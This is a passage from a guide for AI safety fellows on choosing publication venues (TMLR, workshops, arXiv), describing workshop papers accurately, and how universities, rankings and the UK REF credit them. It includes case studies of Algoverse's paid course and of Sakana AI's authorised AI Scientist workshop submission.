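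This standard is easier for small projects to meet than a main track's, where reviewers can reject a correct paper for being minor. It requires stronger evidence than most workshops do. Our fellow tried only one model, so couldn't claim that the classifier detects false answers in language models generally. The fellow could claim that it works on that model and dataset, but would have to rule out other explanations, such as the classifier responding to the topic of the question.

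A twelve-week project can meet this standard if its question is narrow and its experiments are thorough. A LASR team of four has enough time for both, and a MATS fellow working alone might. A SPAR participant working five hours a week almost certainly doesn't. TMLR also welcomes replications, but it rejects papers that merely repeat an idea somebody else has already reproduced.

*How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?* (Robertson, 2026) reports that TMLR rejects about 28% of papers that receive at least three reviews and a decision. That implies an acceptance rate of 72%, slightly above the 68% at UniReps, but it doesn't make TMLR as easy to get into as a workshop. Authors who expect three reviewers and a long discussion probably submit better papers, and the figure leaves out papers that editors rejected without review.

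TMLR permits overlap with earlier workshop work if the workshop has publicly stated in writing that it is non-archival. The NeurIPS guidance for 2026 includes this statement, but a fellow who presents elsewhere should save a copy of the call for papers. A TMLR submission can't reuse any text, figures or results from archival work. A fellow also can't have the same work under review at TMLR and a conference's main track at the same time.

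### How long TMLR takes

A TMLR editor should take on a new submission within a week and find at least three reviewers. Reviewers have two weeks for a paper of up to 12 pages and four weeks for a longer one. The authors then have about two weeks to respond and revise before the reviewers make their recommendations. TMLR aims to reach a decision roughly nine weeks after submission, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

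Robertson compared TMLR's stated timelines with the OpenReview dates for 4,865 papers. TMLR tells authors to expect a decision within about five weeks of the third review, but the median was 45 days, or six and a half weeks, and one paper in ten took more than 72 days. Slow decisions weren't noticeably more likely to be rejections. The data are probably from February 2026, not February 2025 as Robertson writes, because the sample implies about 3,500 acceptances, and Cho, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *2024 TMLR Annual Report*, counted only about 1,735 published papers by mid-December 2024.

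If our fellow submitted on 23 August and all three reviews arrived on time, a median wait would end in late October and a slow one in late November. Either would be in time for most doctoral applications, though a NeurIPS workshop would reply sooner. A LASR team finishing in mid-October would need to submit promptly, because TMLR closed to new submissions from early December to early January in the last two winters.

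The discussion period is harder to fit around a fellowship. Reviewers may ask for another experiment after the stipend and computing budget have run out, and TMLR doesn't normally give authors more than two weeks to respond. Responding to reviewers is another good use for an extension phase.

Rejection is less embarrassing at TMLR than at ICLR. A rejected paper stays on OpenReview, but its authors remain anonymous unless they choose to reveal their names. If they stay anonymous, they can also revise the paper and resubmit it.

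### TMLR's limit on authors

TMLR lets an author submit two solo papers a year, or more if they have co-authors. It uses the more general version of Shah's formula, in which organisers choose how many papers a person can submit with a large team. TMLR set that limit at nine papers a year for teams of nine.

Each author starts the year with a budget of 2. A paper with *a* authors subtracts 1/(1 + 1/2^p + 1/3^p + … + 1/a^p) from each author's budget. With TMLR's settings, *p* is about 0.54, so a nine-author paper subtracts 2/9. The table shows how many papers a year this allows somebody whose papers all have the same number of authors. The journal's reviewers and editors get twice the budget.

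| Authors on each paper | Cost to each author | Papers a year | Papers a year for TMLR reviewers and editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 6 | 12 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 9 | 18 |

A LASR supervisor can therefore submit with six teams of four in a year. A MATS mentor with eight fellows in pairs can submit all four papers, but can't submit any with another cohort that year. If the eight fellows each write their own paper, the mentor can be an author on only three, or on six if they review for TMLR. The mentor can't just leave their name off the others, because TMLR requires papers to list everyone who meets its authorship criteria.

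Every submission counts toward an author's yearly limit, even if the editors reject it without review. A resubmission counts as a new paper, so a fellow who revises and resubmits a solo paper has reached the limit for the year. That is a good reason to get comments at a workshop first.

Shah, one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, acknowledges that this version of the formula is easier to exploit than the simpler one. A solo author who added eight names to every paper could earn about 3.2 papers' worth of credit a year instead of 2. TMLR's authorship rules forbid this, but they are hard to enforce.

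### From TMLR to a NeurIPS poster

TMLR authors can also present at a major conference. In October 2025, the journal joined a track that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR run together for journal papers. According to ICLR, a TMLR paper needs one of three certifications, which the journal's editors award to selected papers. The most relevant one marks work that the reviewers and editor consider suitable for the track. The conference doesn't review the paper again, and it accepts every eligible request until its 150 places are filled. The authors present a poster, but the paper doesn't enter the conference proceedings.

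NeurIPS (2026) lists 88 journal papers on this year's programme: 64 from TMLR, 16 from its older sister journal, JMLR, and eight from a statistics journal. NeurIPS (2025) listed 34, none of them from TMLR. TMLR and JMLR together filled only 80 of the 150 places this year, so the main obstacle for a fellow is probably getting the certification.

Most summer projects cannot get through TMLR in time to be presented the same year. NeurIPS took requests to present until 26 September and required the final version to be online by then. At TMLR's typical speed, authors had to submit by mid-July. A paper accepted in late October would fit ICLR better, which took requests until 25 January in the last round.

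NeurIPS takes reproducibility papers through a separate programme called MLRC. Authors could put a paper forward while TMLR was still reviewing it, but TMLR had to accept it by 30 September. A fellow who reproduces somebody else's result therefore has two specialised outlets, MLRC and BlackboxNLP's new track, but can't publish the same paper in both.

### Where to find a non-archival paper later

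If the organisers made the paper public, its OpenReview page is usually the most reliable official copy. According to TMLR, OpenReview intends to keep the journal's submissions available indefinitely, and workshop papers are on the same site. A workshop's own website is less dependable because volunteers run it and have little reason to maintain it once the workshop stops, as SoLaR appears to have done.

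Neither copy normally comes with a DOI. Databases that cover only journals and formal proceedings omit non-archival papers from both their listings and their citation counts. Google Scholar also counts citations to preprints, but it can list versions with different titles as separate works. The user-feedback paper by Williams and colleagues had one title as a preprint, another at SoLaR and a third at ICLR, so anyone adding up its citations would need to check all three.

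An arXiv preprint gets a permanent identifier and a DOI, and the authors can replace it with a longer version without losing the old one. A fellow should therefore post one preprint, keep its title as stable as possible, and ask people to cite it. arXiv assigns the identifier only when it announces the paper, and moderation can cause delays, according to its help page *Availability of submissions*. Anyone who needs a link for a job application should allow at least a couple of weeks.

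First-time authors also need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Until January 2026, an email address from a university or research institute was enough. A fellow's mentor can often provide the endorsement, and should do so well before the programme ends.

### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions per calendar month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and these generated almost 9,000 support requests.

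闻乐 (2026), in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that rejected papers also use up the allowance. arXiv has kept its separate 2024 limit of three submissions in progress at once. It complained of "thin" papers with a narrow scope and "salami" papers, which slice one project into several publications. A fellow who posts a four-page workshop paper and then the nine-page version as a separate preprint might seem to be publishing salami papers. Replacing the first preprint with the longer version is safer and doesn't use up a new submission.

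Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv lets its volunteer moderators' time determine how much science becomes public, when AI tools can take a researcher from question to result in days. The complaint is reasonable for someone who works that fast, but the limit won't affect a fellow with one paper after twelve weeks.

A mentor who uploads fellows' papers could reach the limit of two papers a month. If eight fellows each finished a paper on 16 October, the mentor could upload two in October and two in each of the next three months, so the last two would wait 11 weeks, until 1 January. Any rejection would make the queue longer. If the fellows worked in pairs and produced four papers, the last two would wait only until 1 November.

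The mentor can avoid the queue because the limit applies only to the person who submits. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get around the limit by having different co-authors submit. Fellows can do the same if they have endorsements. TMLR's limit restricts a busy mentor much more because it counts every author on the paper.

Someone should still check every reference before uploading a paper. arXiv announced in May that it would ban authors for a year if it found clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as citations to papers that don't exist, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). CERN Courier adds that some authors will then have to submit peer-reviewed work before arXiv lifts the restrictions. arXiv holds each author responsible for the whole paper, so a mentor who co-authors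 a separate paper with each of eight fellows is responsible for all eight reference lists.

### Surveys and position papers on arXiv

Policy fellows face a stricter rule for review articles and position papers. In *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv announced that its computer science section would consider these only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Workshop review isn't enough, because arXiv considers it generally less rigorous than conventional peer review. The Decoder notes that the rule doesn't affect ordinary research papers, including those on the social effects of technology.

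So workshop acceptance isn't enough for a fellow to post a position paper on arXiv, though a small experiment can be posted without any acceptance. This is a disadvantage for the 45 or so policy and governance projects in SPAR's spring round, if they produce position papers. For a mentor, having to wait for a conference or journal to accept the paper matters more here than the two-paper limit.

The best alternative depends on the paper. TMLR publishes surveys, and a survey it accepts should qualify for arXiv. BlackboxNLP takes surveys and opinion pieces on interpretability, and papers in its archival track are easy to find without arXiv. For other position papers, a university repository can keep a permanent copy. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, gives Stanford authors a DOI immediately. Fellows without a university can use a general repository such as Zenodo.

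### Comparing the routes

For a fellow with an ordinary research paper, it usually makes sense to post a preprint and submit the paper to a non-archival workshop first, because neither prevents a later submission to TMLR or a main track. The archival track at BlackboxNLP is a better choice for a finished result that nobody plans to extend. In the table, "decision" for arXiv means the paper's public announcement.

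| Route | Time to decision | Depth of review | Permanence | Freedom to publish again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv preprint | Usually days | Moderation only | Permanent page and DOI | Yes, at TMLR, BlackboxNLP and the three main tracks |
| Non-archival workshop | About 3–5 weeks | Usually two or three reviews, often with no author response | Usually an OpenReview page, rarely a DOI | Yes, at most venues |
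| BlackboxNLP abstract | About 7½ weeks in 2026 | Light, and not double-blind | Not in the Anthology | Yes |
| BlackboxNLP archival paper | About 7½ weeks in 2026 | Double-blind review | Anthology page and DOI | No |
| TMLR | About 9 weeks, often longer | At least three reviews and a discussion with the authors | Journal publication on OpenReview | No, but some papers can be presented at a conference |
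| Main track | 12–20 weeks | Several reviews, author response and an area chair's decision | Conference proceedings | No |

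## Algoverse and The AI Scientist: two tests of what acceptance shows

Until a fellow publishes the work elsewhere, a workshop paper mostly gives the fellow feedback and a line on a CV. The value of that line depends on what acceptance shows about the paper. Two cases from 2025 tested this. NeurIPS workshops accepted dozens of papers by students from a paid course, and reviewers at an ICLR workshop gave good scores to a paper an AI system had written.

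### Algoverse's paid course

Algoverse runs a twelve-week online course in which teams of three or four students write a paper with a mentor and submit it to a conference. The course costs $3,325, including computing, and takes each student five to ten hours a week, according to Algoverse's *AI Research Program*. High school students, undergraduates and people working in industry can apply, and Algoverse offers scholarships to strong applicants who can't afford the fee. A team works 180 to 480 hours in total, which is at most 12 weeks of full-time work for one person. A LASR team works at least three times as much.

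The session dates fit workshop deadlines well. One of the summer 2026 sessions was due to end 13 days before the suggested NeurIPS workshop deadline, and one of the spring sessions was due to end 12 days before ICML's.

On 27 October 2025, Algoverse (2025) announced that NeurIPS had so far accepted 60 papers by 230 Algoverse students, up from seven papers the year before. Six of the seven were workshop papers, according to Algoverse (2024). The seventh was probably the one in Algoverse's *Congratulations to our students for their acceptance to NeurIPS High School Track* (2024). That track is a separate competition for school students.

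### The Guardian's report and the founder's reply

In December 2025 the Guardian reported on Algoverse's founder, Kevin Zhu, who had recently finished a bachelor's degree at Berkeley. Zhu claimed 113 AI papers that year, 89 of which were due to appear at NeurIPS that week. Landymore summarises the report for Futurism in *AI “Research” Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say*.

Hany Farid, a computer science professor at Berkeley, had already drawn attention to this output on LinkedIn. He told the Guardian that the papers were a "disaster" and that Zhu "could not have possibly meaningfully contributed" to them. He was also fairly convinced that the whole thing was "vibe coding", or letting AI tools write software with little human attention.

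Zhu would not confirm or deny that AI had written the papers. Zhu said the teams used standard tools such as reference managers and spellcheckers, and sometimes used language models to copy-edit or clarify the text.

Zhu later defended Algoverse at greater length in an online discussion of safety fellowships, calling the Guardian's narrative misleading. Zhu argued that Algoverse's papers were a "rounding error" in the growth of the field and had to meet the same standard as everyone else's. Zhu also argued that the course gives a chance to students who can't get into a university lab. At Berkeley, Zhu had seen the few research places go disproportionately to students from privileged backgrounds.

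Farid is right to question the authorship. Zhu's 113 papers in a year come to about one every three days, far beyond TMLR's yearly limit. Nobody can follow that many projects closely, although Zhu could have helped with each in some smaller way. The criticism of the papers' quality is harder to assess because Landymore doesn't identify an error in any of them.

Zhu has a fair point about the size of the field, but the papers are more noticeable at individual workshops. In the same discussion, a commenter counted Zhu as a co-author of 10 of the 223 papers (4.5%) at one NeurIPS workshop. Landymore cites more than 21,500 NeurIPS submissions and attributes this "overwhelming volume" to people like Zhu, but that total is for the main track, and workshops receive their papers separately.

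### How many were workshop papers?

The published totals differ partly because they count different things.

| Figure | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 60 papers | Algoverse, 27 October 2025 | Students' papers accepted at NeurIPS so far |
| 54 titles in 63 entries | The list in the same announcement | Nine papers appear under two headings each |
| 89 papers | The Guardian, as reported by Landymore | Zhu's papers due at NeurIPS in December |
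| 113 papers | Zhu, as reported by Landymore | Zhu's AI papers that year at all venues |

All 54 papers on the list seem to be workshop papers. Algoverse sorts them under 24 headings, such as "Mechanistic Interpretability" and "Universal Representations" (presumably UniReps), and has no heading for the main track. Some of the headings are hard to match with real workshops. "Spatial Vision and Language Environments" is probably the NeurIPS Workshop on Space in Vision, Language, and Embodied AI. Seven papers, several of them about making AI reasoning more efficient, are under "Entity Reasoning", which looks like a misreading of the abbreviated name of a workshop on efficient reasoning.

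The total probably grew from 60 to 89 mainly because Algoverse was still waiting for decisions in late October. The later additions were almost certainly workshop papers too, because NeurIPS sends main-track decisions in September and a main-track paper should already have been on the October list. Zhu could have written papers outside Algoverse, and some Algoverse teams may not have named Zhu as an author, so neither total necessarily includes the other.

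The figure of 89 may count some papers more than once. If it counts every presentation separately, and papers were repeated as often as on Algoverse's list, it represents about 76 different papers. Algoverse describes its own 60 papers as "unique", but its list, which may have been incomplete, has 54 titles.

### What "accepted to NeurIPS" can mean

A NeurIPS workshop takes place at the conference, under its name and often in the same building, but the workshop's organisers choose its papers, not the conference's reviewers and area chairs. Someone with a poster there can say "accepted to NeurIPS" without inventing anything, though most machine learning researchers would take the phrase to mean the main track.

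Algoverse used to be clearer about this. Its 2024 headline said that six teams had got into "various NeurIPS 2024 Workshops". The 2025 announcement says that NeurIPS accepted the papers, that NeurIPS is the field's most prestigious conference and that publications there "represent groundbreaking contributions". The word "workshop" appears only in one heading on the list. In March 2025, Algoverse (2025) had similarly announced five papers "at ICLR 2025", the first of which was a workshop paper. Algoverse knows that the difference matters, because its staff page describes a programme director's paper as an "ICML main conference Spotlight".

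LASR's wording is ambiguous, like Algoverse's. Two larger institutions make clear in a few words which papers are workshop papers. Stanford AI Lab (2025) includes workshop papers in its list of accepted NeurIPS papers but adds a line naming the workshop. Chalmers, a Swedish university, refers to "accepted papers and workshop contributions".

An accurate description includes the workshop, the conference, the year and what the author presented. Our fellow could write "Poster, Trustworthy AI for Good workshop at NeurIPS 2026 (non-archival)". "Published at NeurIPS" would be wrong for a non-archival paper. A paper accepted by two workshops should be one CV entry with two venues.

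### An AI-written paper at ICLR

The second case was a deliberate experiment. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, developed The AI Scientist with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia. The system uses language models to carry out a machine learning project from idea to finished paper.

The AI Scientist, described in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), proposes ideas and discards any that are too similar to existing papers. It then writes code and runs experiments, trying several versions at each stage and building on the best one. It fills in a conference template section by section, searching for papers to cite, and an automated reviewer scores the result.

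The researchers tested the system on an ICLR 2025 workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, which covers the limitations of deep learning and encourages negative results. They got permission from ICLR's leadership, the workshop's organisers and a university ethics board. After discussions with the organisers, they limited their submissions to three papers so as not to overburden the reviewers. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which ones.

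One paper reported that a new training method had failed to make neural networks better at combining familiar concepts in new ways. Reviewers gave it scores of 6 ("weak accept"), 7 ("accept") and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual acceptance threshold and put it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two papers did not reach the threshold.

The workshop never formally accepted the successful paper. The researchers had agreed beforehand to withdraw it, because the field hadn't decided whether AI-written papers should appear alongside human-written ones. The organisers therefore skipped the meta-review, a final check at which they could still have rejected it, though they said they would probably have accepted it. The paper never appeared on OpenReview's public site. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) explains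 this clearly, but its title uses "publication" for a paper that was withdrawn.

People also did some of the work. They gave the system the workshop's theme, selected its most promising output at each stage and chose the three papers to submit, although they didn't edit any text or code. Lu and colleagues point out that without this selection the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others and at a higher total cost. That is true, but a workshop couldn't have reviewed all the others, and deciding which results are worth submitting is part of a researcher's job.

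The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At that rate, three average papers would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance, and two acceptances would have been typical. One acceptance out of three is therefore slightly worse than average, even though people had picked the best papers to submit.

The researchers reviewed the three papers themselves and concluded that one was good enough for a workshop and none for the main conference. A year earlier, Sakana AI had thought that all three might qualify for a workshop. It also found some embarrassing mistakes, such as crediting a famous neural network design from 1997 to the author of a 2016 work.

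### What the two cases prove

The AI Scientist's result shows that, in early 2025, a paper could pass a workshop's review even though no human had done the research. The reviewers weren't necessarily careless, since they favored the one paper that the researchers also considered good enough and rejected the other two, although with only three papers this could be luck. Newer systems would presumably do better, because Lu and colleagues' automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers from more recent models.

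Algoverse's results suggest that beginners can also get a paper into a workshop after twelve weeks of part-time work with a mentor. Algoverse reports that 15 of 22 teams had papers accepted in its fall 2024 round and 14 of 20 in its winter round. It compares this rate of about 70% with the 30–50% acceptance rates of established institutions at top conferences. If most of the Algoverse teams' papers went to workshops, a better comparison is the 60–70% acceptance rate that Sakana AI gives as typical for workshops, which would make the teams about average.

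Even that may be too favourable, because Algoverse counts teams, and a team can submit to several workshops. If the decisions were independent, a team with a 45% chance at each of two workshops would get into at least one about 70% of the time.

One acceptance is only weak evidence that a paper is sound. Suppose that half of a workshop's submissions are sound, and that it accepts 90% of the sound papers and 50% of the rest, for an overall rate of 70%. An accepted paper then has a 64% chance of being sound, up from 50% before review, while a rejected paper has a 17% chance. These numbers are invented, but at any workshop that accepts more than half of its submissions, a rejection should change a reader's estimate more than an acceptance does.

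Some workshop tracks set an even lower bar. Sakana AI reports that ICLR's Tiny Papers track accepted another group's partly AI-written papers that year, even though the reviewers on average recommended rejection. The track was meant to be inclusive, so the acceptances weren't necessarily mistakes.

Main-track acceptance is better evidence, but it is also noisy. Lu and colleagues use figures from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two groups of reviewers judged the same papers, and one group rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Heavier review also doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the references. Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that an analysis found more than 100 AI-invented citations in accepted NeurIPS papers.

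### Should workshops be stricter?

Some critics think Algoverse's success shows that workshop review is too light. A commenter in the discussion that Zhu joined asked whether the bar for NeurIPS was "so low or so gameable". The opposing view is that workshops are for discussion and their organizers never promised to certify anything. The guidance quoted earlier, on work in progress and optional reviewing, supports this. On this view, a workshop that accepts a flawed paper has still served its purpose if people discuss it.

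The second view is right about what workshops are for, and a much higher bar would shut out the unfinished projects that need them most. But that approach works only if people don't treat acceptance as a credential. Algoverse tells applicants that people who wrote its 2024 papers went on to Stanford, Berkeley and other leading universities. Students who believe a workshop paper will help them get into such universities have a reason to submit one even if they don't want to discuss it, and volunteers have to review it.

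Zhu says conferences and workshops should feel free to raise their standards. Another commenter found it awkward to agree that something is a problem "while turning it into a business". Stricter review would also mean more work for the volunteers, whereas Algoverse could put the word "workshop" back in its headlines without adding to anyone's work.

### Free fellowships and paid courses

Safety fellowships use workshops much as Algoverse does, and they too mention acceptances when they recruit the next group. SPAR is the most similar because it is also remote and part-time.

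The most obvious difference is that LASR pays its participants, while Algoverse charges a team of four up to $13,300, or $3,325 each. Someone who has paid that much expects a paper, which gives a paid course a strong incentive to choose low-risk projects and lenient workshops. The incentive is weaker for free fellowships. Their funders presumably like to see publications too, but it is easier to tell a funder that an ambitious project failed than to tell a customer.

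The programs differ just as much in how selective they are. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, the guide that prompted the discussion with Zhu, lists acceptance rates of about 5% for MATS in summer 2026 and about 20% for SPAR in fall 2025 among people who applied to three to five projects. Algoverse's paid course doesn't seem to have a published rate. Its application takes about five minutes, according to Borderless' *AI Research Program*, a third-party listing, while applicants to one MATS mentor spend 12 hours on a trial problem. Getting into MATS is therefore probably better evidence of ability than getting into a workshop, though the workshop may be the only outside check an Algoverse student gets.

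Algoverse also has a free safety fellowship, separate from its paid course. The *Roadmap* guide dates the fellowship's start to winter 2025–26. Zhu says philanthropic organisations fund it, and the guide's author names the funder as Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, but a commenter who looked for a record of the grant couldn't find one. Algoverse's staff list includes a researcher from Google DeepMind's interpretability team and a professor who works on keeping advanced AI under human control. The 2025 NeurIPS papers came before the fellowship, so they are not evidence of its quality.

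The paid course produces safety research too. About a third of the 54 titles are on topics such as deception, flattery of users and attacks on safety training. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop accepted eight Algoverse papers in 2025 and made two of them spotlights. One of the spotlights, on models that learn broadly harmful behaviour from narrow training, was also chosen for a talk at UniReps.

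## How universities and employers count workshop papers

A workshop acceptance is weak evidence that a paper is sound, but people reading a CV still have to decide how much it counts. Promotion committees, university rankings and national assessments use written criteria, most of which give a non-archival workshop paper little or no credit. Doctoral admissions and AI safety hiring matter most to fellows, but they have hardly any written rules, so the evidence about them comes mostly from the websites of individual professors and programmes.

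### Doctoral admissions

Nobody seems to have published data on whether a workshop paper improves an applicant's chances of getting into a doctoral programme. A useful study would compare applicants with and without a workshop paper who have similar grades and reference letters, but only admissions committees have the records for that.

Professors give general advice about publications. In *How do you break into a career in machine learning?*, Sutton (2020) told someone who had asked for help that applicants don't need publications, but that publications help, and that the higher a programme ranks, the more an applicant needs any help they can get. In a guide for applicants to top deep learning programmes, Dettmers (2018) assumed that they probably already had at least one publication. Both pieces are several years old, and competition has probably become tougher since.

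Some professors also describe what they look for in their own students:

- Renjie Liao, whose page is on the University of Toronto website, asks applicants to list course grades, competition awards and "publications in top-tier conferences", with NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR among the examples. On a literal reading, a workshop paper doesn't qualify.
- In UC San Diego's *Advice to Prospective Students*, Julian McAuley invites emails from applicants who stand out, for example because they have publications in McAuley's area or have worked with one of McAuley's collaborators. A workshop paper could meet the first description, and a well-connected mentor could help with the second.
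- Daniel Lowd, at the University of Oregon, considers the whole application, including grades, research experience, publications, the personal statement and letters.
- Justin Domke, at UMass Amherst, warns that a CV or a link to a paper rarely contains enough information to judge an applicant.

These four people's preferences suggest that a workshop paper is more likely to get an application noticed than to secure admission, though admissions committees may have different preferences. McAuley admits only one or two students in most years, and some competing applicants will have main-track papers.

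A workshop paper may help a fellow more through the reference letter than as a line on the CV. A supervisor who has taken a fellow through a submission can describe how the fellow chose the experiments, dealt with a result that didn't make sense and responded to criticism. There is much less to write about if the fellow never finished a draft. The timing also works well, since NeurIPS workshops send their decisions more than three months before McAuley starts reading applications in January.

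### Faculty hiring and promotion

The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents nearly 300 North American departments, laboratories and companies, has advised universities for decades on how to judge computing researchers. In an early memo, *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, the CRA objected to universities relying only on journal papers, because computing researchers publish much of their best work at conferences.

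Conferences are now well established as publication venues in computing, but this hasn't helped workshops much. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) describes rigorously reviewed conferences as the field's primary venue and gives acceptance rates below 20% as an example of how competitive they are. ICLR's main track was less selective than that in 2026, accepting about 27% of submissions, and a workshop that accepts 60–70% is much less selective still. The paper also lists "early dissemination" among other valuable ways to share research, but doesn't define the phrase, which could cover both workshop papers and preprints.

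The same group's longer advice, *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (2025), is more helpful to workshop authors. It calls venue quality a "useful, but not definitive" guide to how good a paper is, because good papers can appear in weaker venues. A committee that followed this advice would read a workshop paper before dismissing it.

The committee may never consider a candidate's workshop papers, because some guidelines limit review to a few publications. Friedman and Schneider, in *Incentivizing Quality and Impact*, the CRA's 2015 memo, recommend judging candidates for a first faculty job on their best one or two publications, and candidates for tenure (a permanent post) on their best three to five. Oregon State University similarly asks candidates to submit their top three papers, in its *EECS General Promotion and Tenure Manual* (2023). A workshop paper will rarely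 be among those chosen, because by then the author has usually published a longer version or moved on to better work.

Friedman and Schneider make an exception for early reviews, typically in a new professor's third year, when they would accept a presentation of work in progress as evidence that a project is advancing. They also wanted more meetings without published proceedings, a description that broadly fits non-archival workshops. They thought acceptance at such a meeting should be grounds for travel funding, which would have helped Wybitul.

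All of this is only advice, though some departments use it. For example, Swarthmore College's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines* say that the department sends the shorter 2025 document to the college's tenure committee. Universities set the binding rules, and those rules differ on workshops. The table compares University of Colorado Colorado Springs' *Criteria, Standards and Evidence for Reappointment, Promotion and Tenure* (2020), Lafayette College's *Scholarship Requirements* (2023) and the University of Georgia's *Promotion/Tenure Criteria* (2020).

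| Computer science department | Papers expected for tenure | Treatment of workshop papers |
|---|---|---|
| University of Colorado Colorado Springs | 10 refereed papers, two of them "significant" (15 and three for the top research rating) | Can count as refereed, and even as significant |
| Lafayette College | On average, one peer-reviewed journal or conference paper a year | Additional evidence of promise |
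| University of Georgia | At least eight in high-quality refereed journals or conferences | Not mentioned |

Colorado Springs has the most generous policy. It counts a paper as refereed if it received several formal written reviews "before acceptance and publication", and candidates must include the reviews in their files. Most workshops provide two or three reviews, so authors should save them. A non-archival paper may not meet the "publication" requirement, and the department would have to decide whether a public OpenReview page is enough. Regardless of that decision, a paper counts as significant if it has at least 30 citations from other people's work, wherever it appeared.

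Lafayette's list of additional evidence also includes software, invited talks and drafts that the candidate hasn't submitted anywhere. Workshop papers are therefore in the same broad category as unsubmitted drafts, although a committee would presumably prefer a workshop paper. Georgia lets candidates replace a few of the eight papers with books, patents and some other work, but not with workshop papers.

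Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues* (2026) lists NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR but none of their workshops. The one workshop it does list, on machine learning for signal processing, is a separate meeting with its own proceedings. The list also omits the journal TMLR, so a fellow who chose TMLR for its formal status might not get credit everywhere. The university doesn't explain how it uses the list.

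A workshop paper can also count as evidence that a professor supervises students well. The CRA's longer guidance recommends treating student co-authors as evidence of mentoring. Boston University's *CS Department Faculty Expectations* (2022) lists doctoral students' research success as a key indicator of mentoring quality and says a tenure candidate's senior students should be publishing and presenting papers. Lafayette particularly values research that involves its own students, and accepts that involving them may slow a professor down.

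People applying for their first faculty job now have longer to publish main-track papers. The CRA reports that 33% of new assistant professors in 2024 had done a postdoc (a temporary research job after the doctorate), up from 15% in 2018. Workshop papers from a fellowship several years earlier are therefore unlikely to matter much, except as the start of a line of research.

### Rankings that count only full papers

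The website CSRankings ranks computer science departments by their professors' papers at top conferences. According to its FAQ, it includes only the most selective conferences in each area and ignores papers shorter than six pages, so it excludes a four-page workshop paper on both grounds. The site's main audience is prospective doctoral students, so professors have some reason to care about it when they recruit.

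CSRankings also divides the credit for each paper equally among all its authors, including students. A main-track paper by one professor and two students earns the professor's department a third of a point, and a workshop version earns nothing. In December 2023, a user asked CSRankings to add the workshop proceedings of top computer vision conferences. That change wouldn't earn any credit for non-archival papers, which aren't published in proceedings.

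ICORE, which grades computing conferences, applies a conference's grade only to full papers in its main track, not to short papers or satellite events. The China Computer Federation (CCF) has similar exclusions for its list of recommended venues. The foreword to the 2013 edition, *中国计算机学会推荐国际学术会议和期刊目录*, excludes short papers, posters and demonstrations, and describes the list as a reference for Chinese universities evaluating research. A web page about the 2019 edition, *2019 CCF 推荐 会议 列表*, adds companion workshops to the exclusions. By then CCF was advising institutions not to use the list as a simple basis for evaluation, but the same page reports that many Chinese universities had adopted it.

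These criteria make sense for a ranking, which has to compare thousands of papers without its staff reading them, but they are a poor model for an admissions committee, whose members can read an applicant's papers.

### Britain's national assessment

The UK uses the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a periodic assessment, to distribute core research funding among universities. The REF's rules are the most open to workshop papers. REF 2029 (2025), the guidance for the current round, states that assessors will not treat any form of output as inherently better or worse than another. An output must be research, must first become public between 2021 and 2028, and must have an author with a suitable job at the university. A workshop paper on OpenReview could meet all three conditions. The previous round's glossary of output types, *Annex K*, had categories for both conference contributions and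 working papers.

An eligible workshop paper may still not be worth submitting. Each department submits about 2.5 outputs per full-time researcher, so a department with 30 full-time researchers would submit its best 75. If a workshop paper has been expanded for a main track, the longer version is the obvious choice. Submitting both would be a mistake, because assessors count shared material only once and can give the second paper an unclassified score if it adds too little.

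Universities are open to unusual work at the nomination stage, but most of what they finally submit is journal papers. In Bournemouth University's *REF mock exercise 2026* (2026), a rehearsal for the real assessment, researchers could nominate up to five outputs each, including films and musical compositions. McKenna (2026), in *ARMA REF Forum Keynote Presentation Slides*, reports that 82% of the 185,594 outputs in the 2021 assessment were journal papers. Only 2.4% were "diverse outputs", down from 2.9% in 2014. These figures cover every subject, and computing relies on conferences much more than most subjects do, so they don't show how computing departments treated workshop papers. There seems to be no separate count of workshop papers.

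The employment rule matters more to fellowships. A university can submit a paper only if one of its authors has a research role there of at least one day a week, lasting at least a year, and doctoral students don't qualify. On a LASR team's paper, that author would most likely be the supervisor.

### Announcements that add the two together

Universities also count workshop papers when they publicise their research. The University of British Columbia's computer science department announced that it had published 21 papers at a "top international machine learning conference", ICLR 2026. Just below the headline, it specified that nine were in the main conference and 12 in workshops. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2026) announced 88 accepted papers at ICML and immediately broke them down into 72 main-track and 16 workshop papers.

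Both announcements are accurate and much clearer than Algoverse's, but their headline totals are misleading on their own. UBC's total is more than double its main-track output, and MCML's is 22% higher.

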